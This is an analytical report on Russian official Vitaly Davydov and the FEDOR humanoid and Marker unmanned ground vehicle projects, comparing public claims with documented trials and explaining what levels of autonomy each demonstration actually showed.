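# Vitaly Davydov on the Russian robots FEDOR and Marker: what he said and what was demonstrated

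## Who Davydov is, what the foundation does and what "autonomous" can mean

Vitaly Davydov is a Russian official who spoke to the press about military robots as deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI, from its Russian name), a state body that pays for high-risk defence research. The foundation's robots include FEDOR, a humanoid that was developed for rescue work and flew to the International Space Station in 2019, and Marker, an experimental unmanned ground vehicle. In April 2020 Davydov also forecast that robots would gradually replace soldiers, a remark that Atherton's *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (2020) reported in English.

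It takes some care to separate what Davydov said about these robots from what they did in front of witnesses, because several other people spoke for the same projects and "autonomous" can describe very different ways of running a robot.

### Davydov's post

Interfax's *Combat robots to protect Russian oil and gas infrastructure in Arctic* (2014) gives the fullest version of Davydov's title, listing him in October 2014 as deputy general director of FPI and chairman of its scientific and technological board. Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021) lists him in practically the same two roles when he spoke to the state news agency RIA Novosti on 21 April 2020. He therefore held the post for at least five and a half years, though it is unclear when he started or left. English-language reports shorten the title to "deputy director" or "deputy head" and translate the foundation's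 name in several ways, but they refer to the same job.

According to FPI's *О Фонде перспективных исследований*, a set of slides with figures up to 2023, applicants for the largest grants (up to 2 billion roubles over two to three years) must defend their projects before the foundation's scientific and technical council. If the same rule applied when Davydov chaired the council, it judged projects that he then described to journalists, which would make him both well informed and an interested party.

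A man named Vitaly Davydov was deputy head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, in 2011. The Associated Press (2011) quoted him that July on the plan to sink the space station in the Pacific in 2020, and *Space Station to Fall to Earth* (Mosher, 2011) reported that NASA officials responded by calling the statement premature. He may well be the same man as the FPI official. But both reports are older than FPI, and neither Interfax nor Chatham House mentions a space career when introducing the FPI official, so the 2011 remarks cannot safely be attributed to him.

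### What the foundation does

Russia set up FPI under a federal law of 16 October 2012. spbtech.ru's *Foundation for Advanced Research (FPI)* describes its purpose as promoting research for defence and state security that carries "a high degree of risk in achieving qualitatively new results". The state funds this research despite the risk of failure because success would be worth a great deal. The foundation was still active in May 2026, when the head of its AI centre, Alexander Filippov, described work on drones that combine computer vision with navigation by the landscape below, according to www1.ru's *Drones begin to be equipped with computer vision technologies* (2026).

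Journalists and officials often compare FPI with DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), by CNA, a US research organisation with a Navy contract, calls the two "roughly analogous", which seems fair as a description of their task. But DARPA belongs to the US Defense Department, whereas FPI answers to the Russian government as a whole, as the state news agency TASS reported in January 2013. Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, wanted FPI to serve the Interior Ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB) as well as the armed forces. It was to have no more than 100 staff in its first years.

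A RIA Novosti headline of 5 February 2020, listed in a Chatham House footnote, reports an unnamed deputy director general of FPI as saying that the foundation does not compete with DARPA. The headline alone does not show that Davydov made the remark. He held that rank, but so at one time did Igor Denisov, whom TASS's *Advanced Research Foundation finalizing work on underwater drone* quotes on another project.

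Much the same goes for the foundation's best-known statement on military AI. In March 2018 FPI announced that it had prepared proposals on AI standards for the Defence Ministry, and it set out four lines along which Russian work should proceed:

- image recognition, such as software that picks out a truck in a camera picture;
- speech recognition, which would let a machine take spoken orders;
- control of autonomous systems;
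- support of weapons over their life cycle, meaning maintenance and logistics.

A ground robot that finds its own way would draw on image recognition and the control of autonomous systems. CNA attributes the announcement to the foundation without naming a speaker. Davydov is not known to have presented the four lines himself, so this report treats them as FPI's position rather than his.

### From a prototype to a machine in service

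In an interview with the Russian news outlet Sputnik, reposted on dfnc.ru as *Combat Robot "Marker" to be Completed in 2021*, Davydov said that his foundation, FPI, studies technologies and proves that new weapons could be built on them. He said that "relevant governmental customers" decide whether to create a specific weapon. According to the repost, FPI therefore keeps in close contact with the Defence Ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Trade, the FSB, the Emergencies Ministry (Russia's disaster-relief service) and the National Guard, an internal security force. The repost is undated, but it treats 2021 as the following year, which places the interview in 2020.

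FPI describes the same division of labour in terms of technology readiness levels. A full project takes a technology from level 3 to level 6 on the usual nine-level scale. Level 3 is a proof of concept in the laboratory, level 6 is a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and level 9 is a system proven in use. The project produces a team, a technology and a demonstrator, which is a machine built to show that a technique works. The customer later handles series production, spare parts, training, pricing and the question of whether there is demand.

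When Davydov said that the Marker project should be finalised in 2021, he was giving a date for a demonstrator, not for delivery to the army. The lack of an order would not prove that the demonstrator had failed, since a customer may turn down a machine that works. Chatham House recounts that Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, then head of the Defence Ministry's innovation directorate, argued in 2014 that Russian industry had built many robots without regard to what the services needed, and that the products were largely useless. The ministry later tried to collect requirements from the commands first. Even so, its commission for innovative projects approved only 42 of the 120 projects it assessed in 2019.

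FPI's own figures for success also call for caution. The foundation counts 878 results of intellectual work between 2013 and 2023, including patents and software. It transferred 253 of them to federal bodies and state corporations and licensed 514 to other organisations. That is a high rate of hand-over, but FPI's criteria count a project's results as implemented if someone uses them in a planning document or in another FPI project, so a robot could qualify without any units reaching soldiers or rescue workers.

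### Who else spoke for the robots

Andrei Grigoriev, a retired lieutenant general, was the foundation's director and Davydov's superior. The Moscow Times' *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (2013) reported that President Vladimir Putin appointed him in early 2013. Grigoriev spoke with the foundation's authority, and his statements are easy to confuse with a deputy's when an article attributes them only to "FPI".

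Rogozin was a politician. As deputy prime minister he was in charge of the defence industry, and he chaired FPI's board of trustees. He then headed the space agency Roscosmos from May 2018 to July 2022, including when FEDOR flew. His statements tend to be about ambition and money. In January 2014, for instance, he talked on television about robot "avatars", for which the government was to allocate 3 billion roubles that year, according to The Moscow Times' *Government Funds Program for Creating Robot Avatars* (2014).

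Yevgeny Dudorov spoke for the builder as chief executive of Android Technics, which built FEDOR and developed Marker together with FPI. TASS's *Russia's new orbital station to be serviced by robots* still gives him that post, but by April 2026 he was deputy chief executive of a firm called Robotics Corporation, according to TASS's *Russian specialists develop AI system for Teledroid space robot*. A builder knows best what a machine can do, but also has the clearest commercial reason to describe it favourably. Davydov's position was slightly different because he spoke for the body that commissioned the work. He wanted it to succeed but did not have to sell the product.

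### Five ways to send a robot to a hill

Russian definitions of "robot" differ in how much autonomy they require. According to Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, Davydov's fellow deputy Denisov gave a definition in a 2015 interview that included "remote-controlled platforms" as well as systems that make decisions automatically. In the same interview, Denisov described the ideal robot as fully autonomous but conceded that military systems of the day worked under human control. A 2019 article in the journal *Military Thought* used the word only for a system with artificial intelligence that functions independently of a human being. On Denisov's definition, the sentence "the robot reached the target" can be true even if a person steered the machine the whole way.

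Suppose that someone wants a machine to drive to a hill and report what is there.

In teleoperation, a person controls each of the machine's movements from a distance. The operator watches the camera feed, steers around obstacles such as ditches, and decides where to stop and look around. If the radio link drops, no one can drive the machine.

In copying mode, a form of teleoperation suited to humanoids, the operator wears a sensor suit and the robot repeats the operator's movements. Rogozin had something close to this in mind with his avatars, whose operators would control very small motions of the machine. Copying mode can look extremely impressive on film because the robot moves like a person. But the operator chooses the movements, so a good performance is evidence about the robot's joints, motors and sensors, and hardly any evidence about decision-making software.

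Under supervised autonomy, a person marks a hill on a map, and the machine's software finds a path there and avoids obstacles while the person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the machine has only a general mission, such as keeping watch over a district. Its software chooses the hill as a place to inspect, drives the machine there and decides how to respond to what it finds.

In group control, several machines share information and divide a task among themselves. A drone might fly ahead while two vehicles approach the hill from different sides, with one operator or none directing each step. Thomas describes a Russian system, Unikum, which can control ten robots at once, assign them roles, send them to favourable positions and search for targets. An operator remains responsible for any attack.

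| Mode | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the route | Who chooses the action at the hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Operator | Operator, turn by turn | Operator |
| Copying mode | Operator | Operator, by moving | Operator, by moving |
| Supervised autonomy | A person | Software; the person can step in | Software within the set task; the person for anything beyond it |
| Full autonomy | Software, within a general mission | Software | Software |
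| Group control | Usually one person, for the whole group | Software, which divides up the ground | Varies; in Unikum the operator answers for an attack |

Real machines rarely fit a single category of autonomy. A vehicle may drive itself while a person controls its gun, in which case "autonomous" accurately describes only the driving. Russia divided control this way in 2019, when specialists wrote that only a remote human operator was trusted with the decision to open fire.

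The table leaves out programmed robots. Russian specialists distinguish these robots, which follow a program fixed beforehand, from adaptive ones, which adjust when conditions change. A programmed vehicle can reach the hill with nobody touching the controls because somebody chose every turn the day before. In a short film, it would look the same as a vehicle that had planned its own route. An unexpected obstacle would show the difference, but the organisers would have to allow one in the demonstration.

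### Comparing a claim with a demonstration

Judging how well a demonstration supports a claim requires knowing who made the claim, when they made it and what they said, as well as what the machine then did, who observed it and whether a person was controlling it. The observer matters because a developer can choose which run to publish, while an outsider at a trial also sees the failures.

In October 2014, Davydov told Interfax that FPI was working on undersea robots and "autonomous gadgets" that could protect infrastructure, control the waters, and detect, track and, "if necessary", destroy "a potential enemy". These remarks did not concern FEDOR or Marker. He was describing work in progress, and he gave no delivery date and mentioned no demonstration. He also did not say who would decide that destruction was necessary, which is the point on which the word "autonomous" most needs explaining.

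On 8 May 2020 the Vityaz, an unmanned submersible of which FPI was a key developer, reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench. According to CNA, it navigated independently at the bottom with the help of onboard AI. CNA works from Russian-language open sources and did not observe the dive. This supports one element of what Davydov described, an undersea machine that finds its own way, but CNA's account of the dive does not mention detecting, tracking or destroying an enemy.

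## FEDOR: a rescue android that flew to the space station

Davydov's one known statement about FEDOR dates from 19 July 2016, when the robot was still called Avatar, and most of it concerned a delay. He said the robot had not yet cleared its obstacle course and the tests were postponed until the third quarter of the year, according to TASS's *Tests of Russia's Avatar humanoid robot postponed till 3rd quarter of 2016* (2016). FPI had first planned the tests for late 2015 and then for the spring of 2016.

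He attributed the delay to "several problems" that had come up during the work and to FPI's decision to make the robot's "exam" harder. Both explanations may be true, but he didn't specify the problems or the added requirements, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the delay came from the harder exam.

He also said the robot was learning to drive. FPI's laboratory staff had practised this on a test bench, where the robot turned the steering wheel, changed gear, "automatically" picked out the roadway, the roadside and the markings, and went around obstacles. He did not say whether the obstacles were real or simulated. This is the nearest Davydov came to calling the robot autonomous, and the claim covers only one task on a test bench. By "learning" he seems to have meant that engineers were preparing the robot for the task, rather than that it was improving by itself from experience.

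No statement by Davydov has been found on self-learning or on FEDOR's purpose, its use in space, the 2017 film of it firing pistols or its 2019 flight. The available statements on these subjects come from Rogozin, FPI as an institution and the managers of Android Technics.

### Rescue robot or combat android

The TASS report adds, in its own words rather than Davydov's, that the robot began as a project for the Emergencies Ministry and that its designers only later saw military uses for most of its components. Earlier statements suggest that the military interest came first. In the summer of 2013, FPI said it intended to develop robotic avatars to replace humans on the battlefield, according to The Moscow Times. In March 2014, Rogozin outlined plans for an "Avatar-type combat android", as Alexandrova reported in *Russia creating combatant androids of Avatar type*.

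Rogozin's android was to copy the movements of an operator in a special suit and relay the resistance it met, so that the operator could control the force of its grip. The first stage was due to end in 2015 with field tests of its ability to cross an obstacle zone, work with tools and drive a car. Davydov was still talking about an obstacle course and a car in July 2016, so the combat android and the rescue robot were probably one project described to different audiences. "Rescue robot" is accurate in the sense that the Emergencies Ministry issued the technical assignment.

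Rogozin also complained that Russia's existing military robots each needed a specialised team and differed little in principle from the "teletanks" of the 1930s and 1940s. The same criticism applies to an android that copies the movements of a person in a control suit. It can do more kinds of work than a teletank, but it still needs an operator the whole time it is working.

President Putin saw a humanoid from the programme in January 2015 at TsNIITochMash, a weapons institute outside Moscow. Under an operator's control, it rode a quad bike round a test track and hit a target with five good shots. *Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run* (The Moscow Times, 2015) reports that in June FPI's director, Grigoriev, promised that the robot would learn to run and complete an obstacle course by the end of the year. Davydov confirmed in an interview thirteen months later that the obstacle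 course had not gone as planned.

By 9 December 2016, Alexander Permyakov, then head of the robot's builder, Android Technics, had told TASS that the robot, by now renamed FEDOR, had met every condition of the ministry's assignment. The tasks included climbing stairs, crossing construction debris, unlocking and opening a door, switching on a light, and using a car and a fire extinguisher. His engineers had taken many of them from the service instructions of human rescuers. Permyakov did not mention running, but he said the robot could also do the splits, which had helped it past an obstacle in the tests.

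He was vouching for his own product, and the TASS report quotes nobody from the ministry or FPI to confirm the result. He acknowledged, however, that the hands' fine movements still needed hundreds and perhaps thousands of hours of programming.

### The suit and the software

On its page *Rescuer UCS-RS*, Android Technics gives the project a narrower aim than the politicians did: "development of a technology for remote control of a robotic platform", using sensors with feedback. Copying mode was therefore central to the project from the start.

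Dudorov described the equipment in The New Defence Order. Strategy's 2019 interview *FEDOR*. The operator wears a head-mounted display and a rigid exoskeleton with sensors, hinged joints and motors. When the operator bends an arm, the suit registers the movement and sends it to a laptop over USB. A control program there sends matching commands to the robot over Ethernet, and the robot's arm bends the same way. An operator can use a joystick instead, but Dudorov called this less natural and less precise.

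According to Permyakov, the robot could build a 3D map of a room, recognise an object or an obstacle, and carry out a prescribed action such as picking up a key and unlocking a door, all without being steered. He limited this to "narrow scenarios". A person had decided beforehand that the robot should look for a key and what it should do next, and the robot's software then found the key.

He also said that self-learning was "not incorporated" in the model the company was then showing, but he expected it to come later. A year on, Space Daily's *Not Your Grandpa's Robot* (2017) still treated it as something the robot might acquire in the future.

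Published figures for the robot agree more closely on height than on mass. ITMO News, a Russian university's news site, gives a height of up to 180 cm, a mass of about 160 kg and a power of 20 horsepower. Another published specification gives 182 cm, 106 kg and one hour of continuous operation. The two masses differ only in the order of their digits, so one may be a misprint, but they could also describe different copies of the robot. TASS's *Russia's android robot to stay 4 more days in orbit than planned* reports that Android Technics made the demonstration prototype in 2016 and an exhibition model for VDNKh, a Moscow exhibition park, in 2018. One hour of operation, if correct, would be short for work in a collapsed building.

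### The pistol film

In April 2017 a film of FEDOR firing two handguns at once drew attention well beyond Russia. Sicard (2017) reported in *This Russian Gun-Slinging Robot Is Definitely Not A Terminator, Russia Insists* that the robot's creators said marksmanship helped develop its decision-making and motor skills. Rogozin shared a clip and wrote on Twitter, "We are not creating a Terminator". He said Russia was creating artificial intelligence that would be of great practical use in various fields.

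The explanation about motor skills is plausible, because aiming a pistol and absorbing the recoil test an arm. The part about decision-making is harder to assess, because it is unclear from Sicard's article how the robot was controlled in 2017. An operator had controlled the shots that Putin watched in 2015, and if the same was true in 2017, the operator made the decisions. If the robot was following a prescribed scenario, its software may have found the target, but somebody had still chosen shooting as the task.

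Rogozin's talk of artificial intelligence also went further than Permyakov's description of the software four months earlier. Whether or not the comparison with a Terminator was fair, the military interest was real. Alexandrova's 2014 article had listed the ability to use weapons among the advantages of human-shaped robots.

### A new owner

On 19 September 2018 FPI announced that its board of trustees had decided to give the FEDOR demonstration model to Roscosmos. Sputnik's *Russian Scientists Send FEDOR Robot to Roscosmos to Get Ready for Spaceflight* (2018) quotes the foundation's statement, which presents the transfer as a way to use its results "in the interests of the public". Deputy prime minister Yury Borisov led the meeting. Rogozin, the robot's best-known supporter, was by then head of Roscosmos, but nothing in the announcement shows that he arranged the transfer.

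Dudorov told The New Defence Order. Strategy that the Emergencies Ministry had proved "not ready" to develop uses for humanoid robots in the near future, so Android Technics offered the results to the nuclear and space industries instead. The ministry, the customer that had set the assignment, did not adopt the robot. By FPI's criteria the project could still count as a success, since a state corporation had received its product.

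The engineers had not designed FEDOR for space. Dudorov said that they had to improve it significantly before it met even the minimum standards for research equipment sent into orbit. In December 2016 TASS had reported that the robot would fly in 2021 as the only passenger of a new spacecraft, Federatsiya, and the transfer announcement still indicated that it would use that craft. FEDOR instead flew in 2019 on an ordinary Soyuz, under the name Skybot F-850.

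### The flight of 2019

A Soyuz-2.1a rocket launched the robot on 22 August 2019 aboard the uncrewed Soyuz MS-14. Russia had never before used this type of rocket to send a Soyuz spacecraft to the station.

The first attempt to dock, on Saturday 24 August, failed. The Moscow Times' *Russian Spacecraft Carrying Humanoid Robot Docks With Space Station* attributes the failure to problems with the automatic docking system. FEDOR was a passenger, so the failure is not evidence for or against its abilities. The second attempt succeeded on Tuesday 27 August.

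On board, the robot worked in copying mode, so the person in the suit chose each movement. Dudorov said it was controlled this way for safety. (According to the magazine, the interview took place shortly before the launch, but he describes the flight in the past tense, so he may have added some answers afterwards.) The suit, the laptop and the operator were on the station with the robot, which also avoided the problem of a long radio link.

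The experiments mostly concerned fine motor skills in weightlessness. Interfax's *Russian cosmonauts begin spacewalk training with robot assistant* (2026) reports that the robot used a drill and a towel, handled electrical connectors, and completed the whole planned scientific programme. Roscosmos described the work with connectors on 30 August as a simulated repair of cables on the station's outer surface. The robot did this inside the station, so it did not have to cope with vacuum, large temperature swings or holding on to the exterior.

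The capsule landed in Kazakhstan on 7 September, Moscow time. Dudorov said the hardest technical job on board was moving the robot from the Soyuz into the station and back, which required the crew to coordinate their movements. He said there had been no other difficulties.

That is hard to reconcile with the problem of the robot's legs. Soon after the landing, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia's Humanoid Robot Says It Wants to Build Robot Colonies In Space* that they were long and ill-suited to life on the station. A robot built to climb stairs and cross rubble doesn't need to walk in weightlessness, and long legs take up room in a cramped module. Perhaps Dudorov did not count this as a difficulty because the experiments focused on the hands. It was still one of the trip's more useful findings for a future space robot, and Rogozin said that the next generation would have no legs.

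On 11 September Dudorov said that FEDOR could not replace human astronauts on spacewalks. The developers also said they were retiring the robot because it had "fulfilled" its mission. The two statements are compatible if the mission was to try out copying mode in weightlessness, which the flight did. The flight was hardly a test of work in open space, and it provided no evidence of self-learning.

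Larger promises continued after the flight. People posting on a Twitter account in the robot's name, opened on 23 July 2019, called for "colonies of robotic avatars" to conquer the planets and predicted that robots would one day maintain space stations without human help. Nothing links these posts to Davydov. Rogozin said that a robot on the Moon would need artificial intelligence to operate itself, because signals take time to travel there. FEDOR's work on the station, with its operator close by, did not test this kind of autonomy.

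### FEDOR's retirement and the legless Teledroid

The robot that flew is now at the Gagarin Cosmonaut Training Centre, where cosmonauts sometimes use it for training. Lenta.ru's *В России рассказали о «пенсии» робота Федора* (2026) reported this on 20 July, citing a Komsomolskaya Pravda article that described FEDOR as outdated and no longer fit for serious tasks. Replicas stand in the developer's warehouses and at VDNKh.

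FEDOR's successor on the station is Teledroid, also from Android Technics, which has a torso and two arms but no legs and is meant to work outside. Dudorov said in TASS's *Russia's Teledroid robot to be sent to ISS in 2026* (2026) that the robot would prepare a work area before a cosmonaut came out and clear it up afterwards, leaving only the critical operations to the human.

Cosmonauts can control it in a copying mode like FEDOR's, an automatic mode, or a supervisory mode, in which the cosmonaut gives a spoken order, such as to pick up a hammer, and the robot uses its cameras to carry it out. Yury Chebotaryov, who prepares the crew for the experiment, told Interfax that copying is the hardest work for cosmonauts. If the supervisory mode works, it will spare the operator the task that took all of their attention with FEDOR.

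Teledroid flew in 2026, but later than planned. An official at TsNIIMash, the Roscosmos institute in charge of the experiment, had announced a summer date. Its control system arrived first, on the cargo ship Progress MS-35, as Sputnik's *ISS Receives Control System For Russia's Future Space Humanoid Robot* (2026) reported on 19 September. The robot followed on Progress MS-36, which lifted off on 24 November and docked two days later, according to RIA Novosti's *Грузовик "Прогресс МС-36" пристыковался к МКС* (2026).

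Kommersant's *На МКС отправился российский антропоморфный робот «Теледроид»* (2026) describes a programme of 40 sessions. The crew will practise on a simulator, then with the robot inside the station, and finally with the robot outside, once the cosmonauts Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina have mounted it on the Nauka module during a spacewalk. Roscosmos's head, Dmitry Bakanov, expects Teledroid to start work in the first quarter of 2027, according to Tserkovny's *Российский робот "Теледроид" начнет работу на МКС в первом квартале 2027 года* (2026).

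## Marker: what was promised and what the trials showed

Davydov was more specific about Marker than about FEDOR. In the 2020 interview that dfnc.ru reposted, he said FPI planned a demonstrator of five robotic platforms with payload modules. The payloads he listed were small arms, a machine gun, a grenade launcher (including an automatic one), and cartridges for launching drones or loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target. He said the demonstrator would be finished in 2021, so his account is fairly easy to check.

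Davydov's remarks closely match those in *Russian Military Robot to Be Armed With Kamikaze Drones* (Global Times, 2020). This Sputnik story dates them to 21 April 2020, the day of his forecast about soldiers. He said Marker's drones would provide "both reconnaissance and destruction of enemy targets". He also mentioned a rocket launcher, which is probably the grenade launcher in another translation. Sputnik first wrote that Marker "may" carry drones and then, paraphrasing Davydov, that it "will". "May" seems the safer reading because he was describing interchangeable modules.

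Davydov also said that the Defence Ministry was following the project closely and that the Emergencies Ministry and the FSB might use the vehicle, according to The National Interest's *Is Russia Developing Robots Capable of Launching Kamikaze Drones?* (2020). The magazine added that Marker was due to enter service by 2025, but did not attribute that date to Davydov, who had said that adoption was not FPI's decision.

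Davydov is not known to have said anything about Marker's autonomy, AI or behaviour in a group. After his remarks on explosive drones, the defence news site Army Recognition states that Marker launches many drones automatically and that each can work alone or in a group, but it doesn't attribute this to him. The detailed claims on these subjects come from Dudorov, FPI's press office and Oleg Martyanov, who headed the foundation's robotics centre.

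### How the vehicle works

Army Technology reports that work on Marker began in March 2018 and that the robot weighs 3 tonnes. On its page *Marker*, Android Technics says the purpose is to develop key robotics technologies on a "demonstration sample", which agrees with Davydov's account of Marker as a demonstrator.

The first vehicles ran on tracks, and wheeled ones came later. The tracked version has a fast-turning module on top that can hold two weapons or instruments and operate each independently. Marker's electronics are also modular, with an open information architecture that lets engineers add new equipment without major changes to the vehicle.

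To drive itself, Marker has to turn camera images into a path. Boris Vishnyakov of GosNIIAS, a state aviation research institute that worked on the project, listed the software modules in a TASS interview that Army Recognition republished in 2021. They probably work together roughly as follows. One module divides the image into regions such as ground, bushes and tree trunks, and another estimates the distance to each. The software then locates the vehicle, judges which patches of ground it can cross and draws a path over them towards the goal. If a ravine comes into view, the software marks it as impassable and draws a new path.

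FPI said an operator could control Marker remotely, or the robot could work in a pair with a soldier and take its targets from the sight of the soldier's weapon. When they work as a pair, the soldier aims a rifle at a target and the robot's turret turns to aim at it too. The soldier finds and selects the target, and the robot provides a heavier weapon and a fast, steady mount.

Samuel Bendett, an analyst at CNA, described a more ambitious plan in a talk at the US think tank CNAS, transcribed as *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). The operator would only designate a target, and the robot would decide how to reach it and which weapon to use. Bendett added that, under Russia's official position, a human would always be part of the decision. A person still picks the target in both versions, so this would be supervised autonomy.

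Drones would extend what the vehicle can see. Marker can sense its surroundings to a little over 100 metres, a short distance for finding a route across country. Martyanov said in TASS's *Russia to conduct final tests on Marker combat robot in 2021* (2020) that larger drones would map the terrain, search for targets and help set the vehicle's route, while small strike drones would attack. He said in Defence Blog (2020) that FPI wanted more autonomy because an operator could control the robot from no more than 2 to 5 km away. FPI wanted Marker to work as far away as its range allowed, which is up to 500 km according to the article.

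FPI's best-known sentence about the project is that combat robots are evolving towards more autonomy, with "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". iHLS's *Will Infantrymen Become Spotters for Robots?* attributes it to the foundation, not to Davydov. The sentence describes a general direction for combat robots, not how much of the operator's work Marker had already taken over.

### The film and the trials of 2019

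FPI released a film of Marker in February 2019. Rovery, in *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV*, identified a Kalashnikov machine gun and two anti-tank guided missiles on the turret. iHLS listed anti-tank grenade launchers instead of missiles, and Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Pursues Artificial Intelligence for Military Application* (2019) listed an assault rifle instead of a machine gun. Specialists disagreed even about weapons that were in plain view, so they could hardly judge the software from the same footage.

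The film showed the turret following an infantryman's rifle, and it also showed three groups of five quadcopters. iHLS noted that the drones might be helping Marker find targets, or that the editing might only suggest a link. Three years later, Popular Science's *Russia’s Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* described the vehicle as moving in formation with the 15 drones. iHLS's more cautious reading is better, because drones and a vehicle can appear in the same shot without exchanging information.

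FPI tested two prototypes that summer, on 9 July, and finished the first stage of the project at the Magnitogorsk test site on 25 July. Army Technology reported that in August, at a military training ground in Chelyabinsk, Marker tracked targets autonomously and hit them. Its account does not give the number of targets, the distance or who selected them. The last omission is the most important, because software can keep a gun on a moving target after a person has selected it.

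On 17 October 2019, FPI tested a module that launches a group of small reconnaissance drones, as Rovery (2019) reported that December. A launcher for reconnaissance drones therefore already existed when Davydov spoke of them in April 2020.

### Thirty kilometres through the snow

In TASS's *Russia’s top brass to hold firing tests of latest combat robot* (2020), FPI's director, Grigoriev, said on 30 July that the next round of trials would test driving and firing in August, with Defence Ministry units taking part. That month the developers brought two Markers to the Army-2020 exhibition, where one stood on display and the other demonstrated "elements of autonomous movement". By the end of the year, soldiers of the Central Military District had also operated Marker during an exercise at the Chebarkul range. This may have been the joint trial Grigoriev meant, but it's unclear how well the robot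 shot there.

In Marker's best-documented drive, a wheeled version covered 30 km of snow-covered forest-steppe in the Chelyabinsk region in an hour and a half, an average of 20 km/h. FPI announced the result on 30 December, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia Tests Modular Unmanned Ground Vehicle Prototype* (2020). In its statement in Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle*, the foundation said that the vehicle received the coordinates of its destination and relied on machine vision to get there. It could change its route when it met trees, ravines, bushes or rising ground.

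This is a real achievement if it happened as FPI described. At 20 km/h, a vehicle that detects objects 100 metres ahead has about 18 seconds to respond before reaching them, and Marker had no prepared road to follow. But the only account comes from FPI, which paid for the robot and gave no figure for how often a person had to step in.

Even a 30 km drive without any interventions would only loosely limit the estimate of how often the vehicle needs help. If interventions happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of completing 30 km without one is e^(−30*r*). This chance falls to 5% when 30*r* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on *r* is about 3/30, or one intervention per 10 km. (The calculation is the author's, not FPI's.) A vehicle that needed help every 15 km on average would still complete such a drive unaided about one time in seven.

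The calculation also assumes that FPI would have announced the result however the drive went. If the engineers made several attempts and published the best one, the true intervention rate could be higher. Even with an average of one intervention every 10 km, they would have a roughly even chance of completing at least one run without any in 14 attempts. The rate also probably varies with terrain, since a vehicle gets into trouble more often in a ravine than on open steppe.

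Reliability matters more the farther the robot goes. If Marker gets stuck 10 km away and its operator can control it only within 5 km, somebody has to fetch it or at least drive closer.

Army Recognition's *Russian Marker UGV autonomously runs 30 km over rugged terrain* reported that the next drives would be 50, 100 and 200 km. FPI later said Marker had driven 100 km in fully autonomous mode in summer 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts*. If nobody intervened during that drive, the same calculation lowers the upper limit on the intervention rate to about one per 33 km. It is unclear what terrain the vehicle crossed, how often anyone helped it, or whether it ever attempted 200 km.

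None of these drives is known to have included jamming. A vehicle that steers itself can keep going without a radio link, but it still has to determine its position. If Marker used satellite navigation to find its destination, an enemy could interfere with that too. FPI knew about the problem. In June 2020 Martyanov said a special laboratory was working on controlling the robot under active jamming.

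Enemy fire would add other difficulties, such as a broken camera or the need to leave an easy route because it is exposed. Driving to a set of coordinates also involves no choice of targets. Martyanov described separate firing tests in which Marker faced 15 to 20 targets, some with signs of being armed or military and others without. TASS wrote that the robot was "capable of distinguishing between civilians and military personnel", but Martyanov's own words, "We are teaching the Marker to determine the difference", describe work in progress. He gave no error rate. Targets with clear signs are much easier to sort than people who hide their weapons.

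### Guard duty at Vostochny

In October 2021 Marker had a trial as a guard at Vostochny, a cosmodrome in the Russian Far East. The trial began on 8 October, and FPI announced its end on 21 October in TASS's *Cutting-edge Marker robot patrols Vostochny spaceport in Russia’s Far East*. One wheeled vehicle with cameras checked the perimeter, power lines and utilities. FPI said the vehicle followed a designated route "in a fully autonomous mode" and went around obstacles.

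"Fully autonomous" here refers to the driving. People had chosen the route, so in the terms used for the robot on the hill, this was supervised autonomy. Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, which hosted the trial, said that Marker worked in both remote-controlled and autonomous modes. The two accounts are compatible if operators took over for some tasks outside the patrols, but Rogozin's describes the whole trial better. FPI also said that the hybrid power unit allowed up to three days of "autonomous operation", which refers to energy supply, not decision-making.

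The press office of Android Technics acknowledged that before Marker could identify intruders, someone would have to enter all the employees into a database and teach the robot to tell friend from foe. After ten days of trials the company had "a report and a plan to adjust the system". Marker had patrolled, recognised buildings and other infrastructure, and interacted with the guards, but it had not identified people who should not be there. Army Technology's later profile includes unauthorised personnel among the intruders that the vehicle can identify, but the Vostochny trial doesn't support that claim.

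Guarding is still a sensible use for such a machine. The Modern War Institute describes a guard version of Marker for closed sites that need frequent patrols over a large area. On these sites, the route is known in advance and a mechanic is always nearby.

### The weapon modules

The project kept close to Davydov's schedule. Marker went through acceptance tests in December 2021, and Android Technics completed its work in January 2022. The developers built two tracked and three wheeled platforms, matching the total of five he had announced.

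The evidence for Davydov's list of modules is weaker. FPI tested a gun and launched reconnaissance drones in 2019, but work on other payloads continued long after the project ended. In May 2023, months after Rogozin had begun promoting Marker as an anti-tank weapon for the war in Ukraine, Dudorov told TASS that specialists were still fine-tuning the use of small arms, grenade launchers and Kornet anti-tank missiles. By then Rogozin had posted a film of a Marker test in which a Kornet hit a mock enemy bunker, which shows that the vehicle can carry and fire a missile. Davydov's list did not include anti-tank missiles, though he had allowed for different configurations.

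The strike drones were also late. In June 2020, TASS reported Martyanov as saying that reconnaissance and strike drones were already an organic part of Marker. But The EurAsian Times' *Russia's 'Tank Hunter' Marker Robots Receive More Firepower* reports that when Dudorov presented the BAS-80 strike drone in 2023, he said the company had tried it with Marker but tested it without explosive. Martyanov may have been thinking of a different drone. There is no known public demonstration of Marker destroying a target with a strike drone.

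### Five vehicles or one group

Five robots can drive along the same track without cooperating. To work as a group, they would have to divide the ground between them and share their positions and a map, so that when one vehicle detects a ravine the others avoid it. If two of them detected the same target from different sides, their software would have to identify it as one target, assign it to one vehicle and keep the others out of the line of fire. If one broke down or lost radio contact, the rest would have to take over its share of the work.

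A group of vehicles also makes more work for its operator. If each vehicle needed help once every 10 km, the upper limit from the 30 km drive, five vehicles travelling at 20 km/h would need help a total of ten times an hour. One person could perhaps manage that on a training ground, but not easily in combat.

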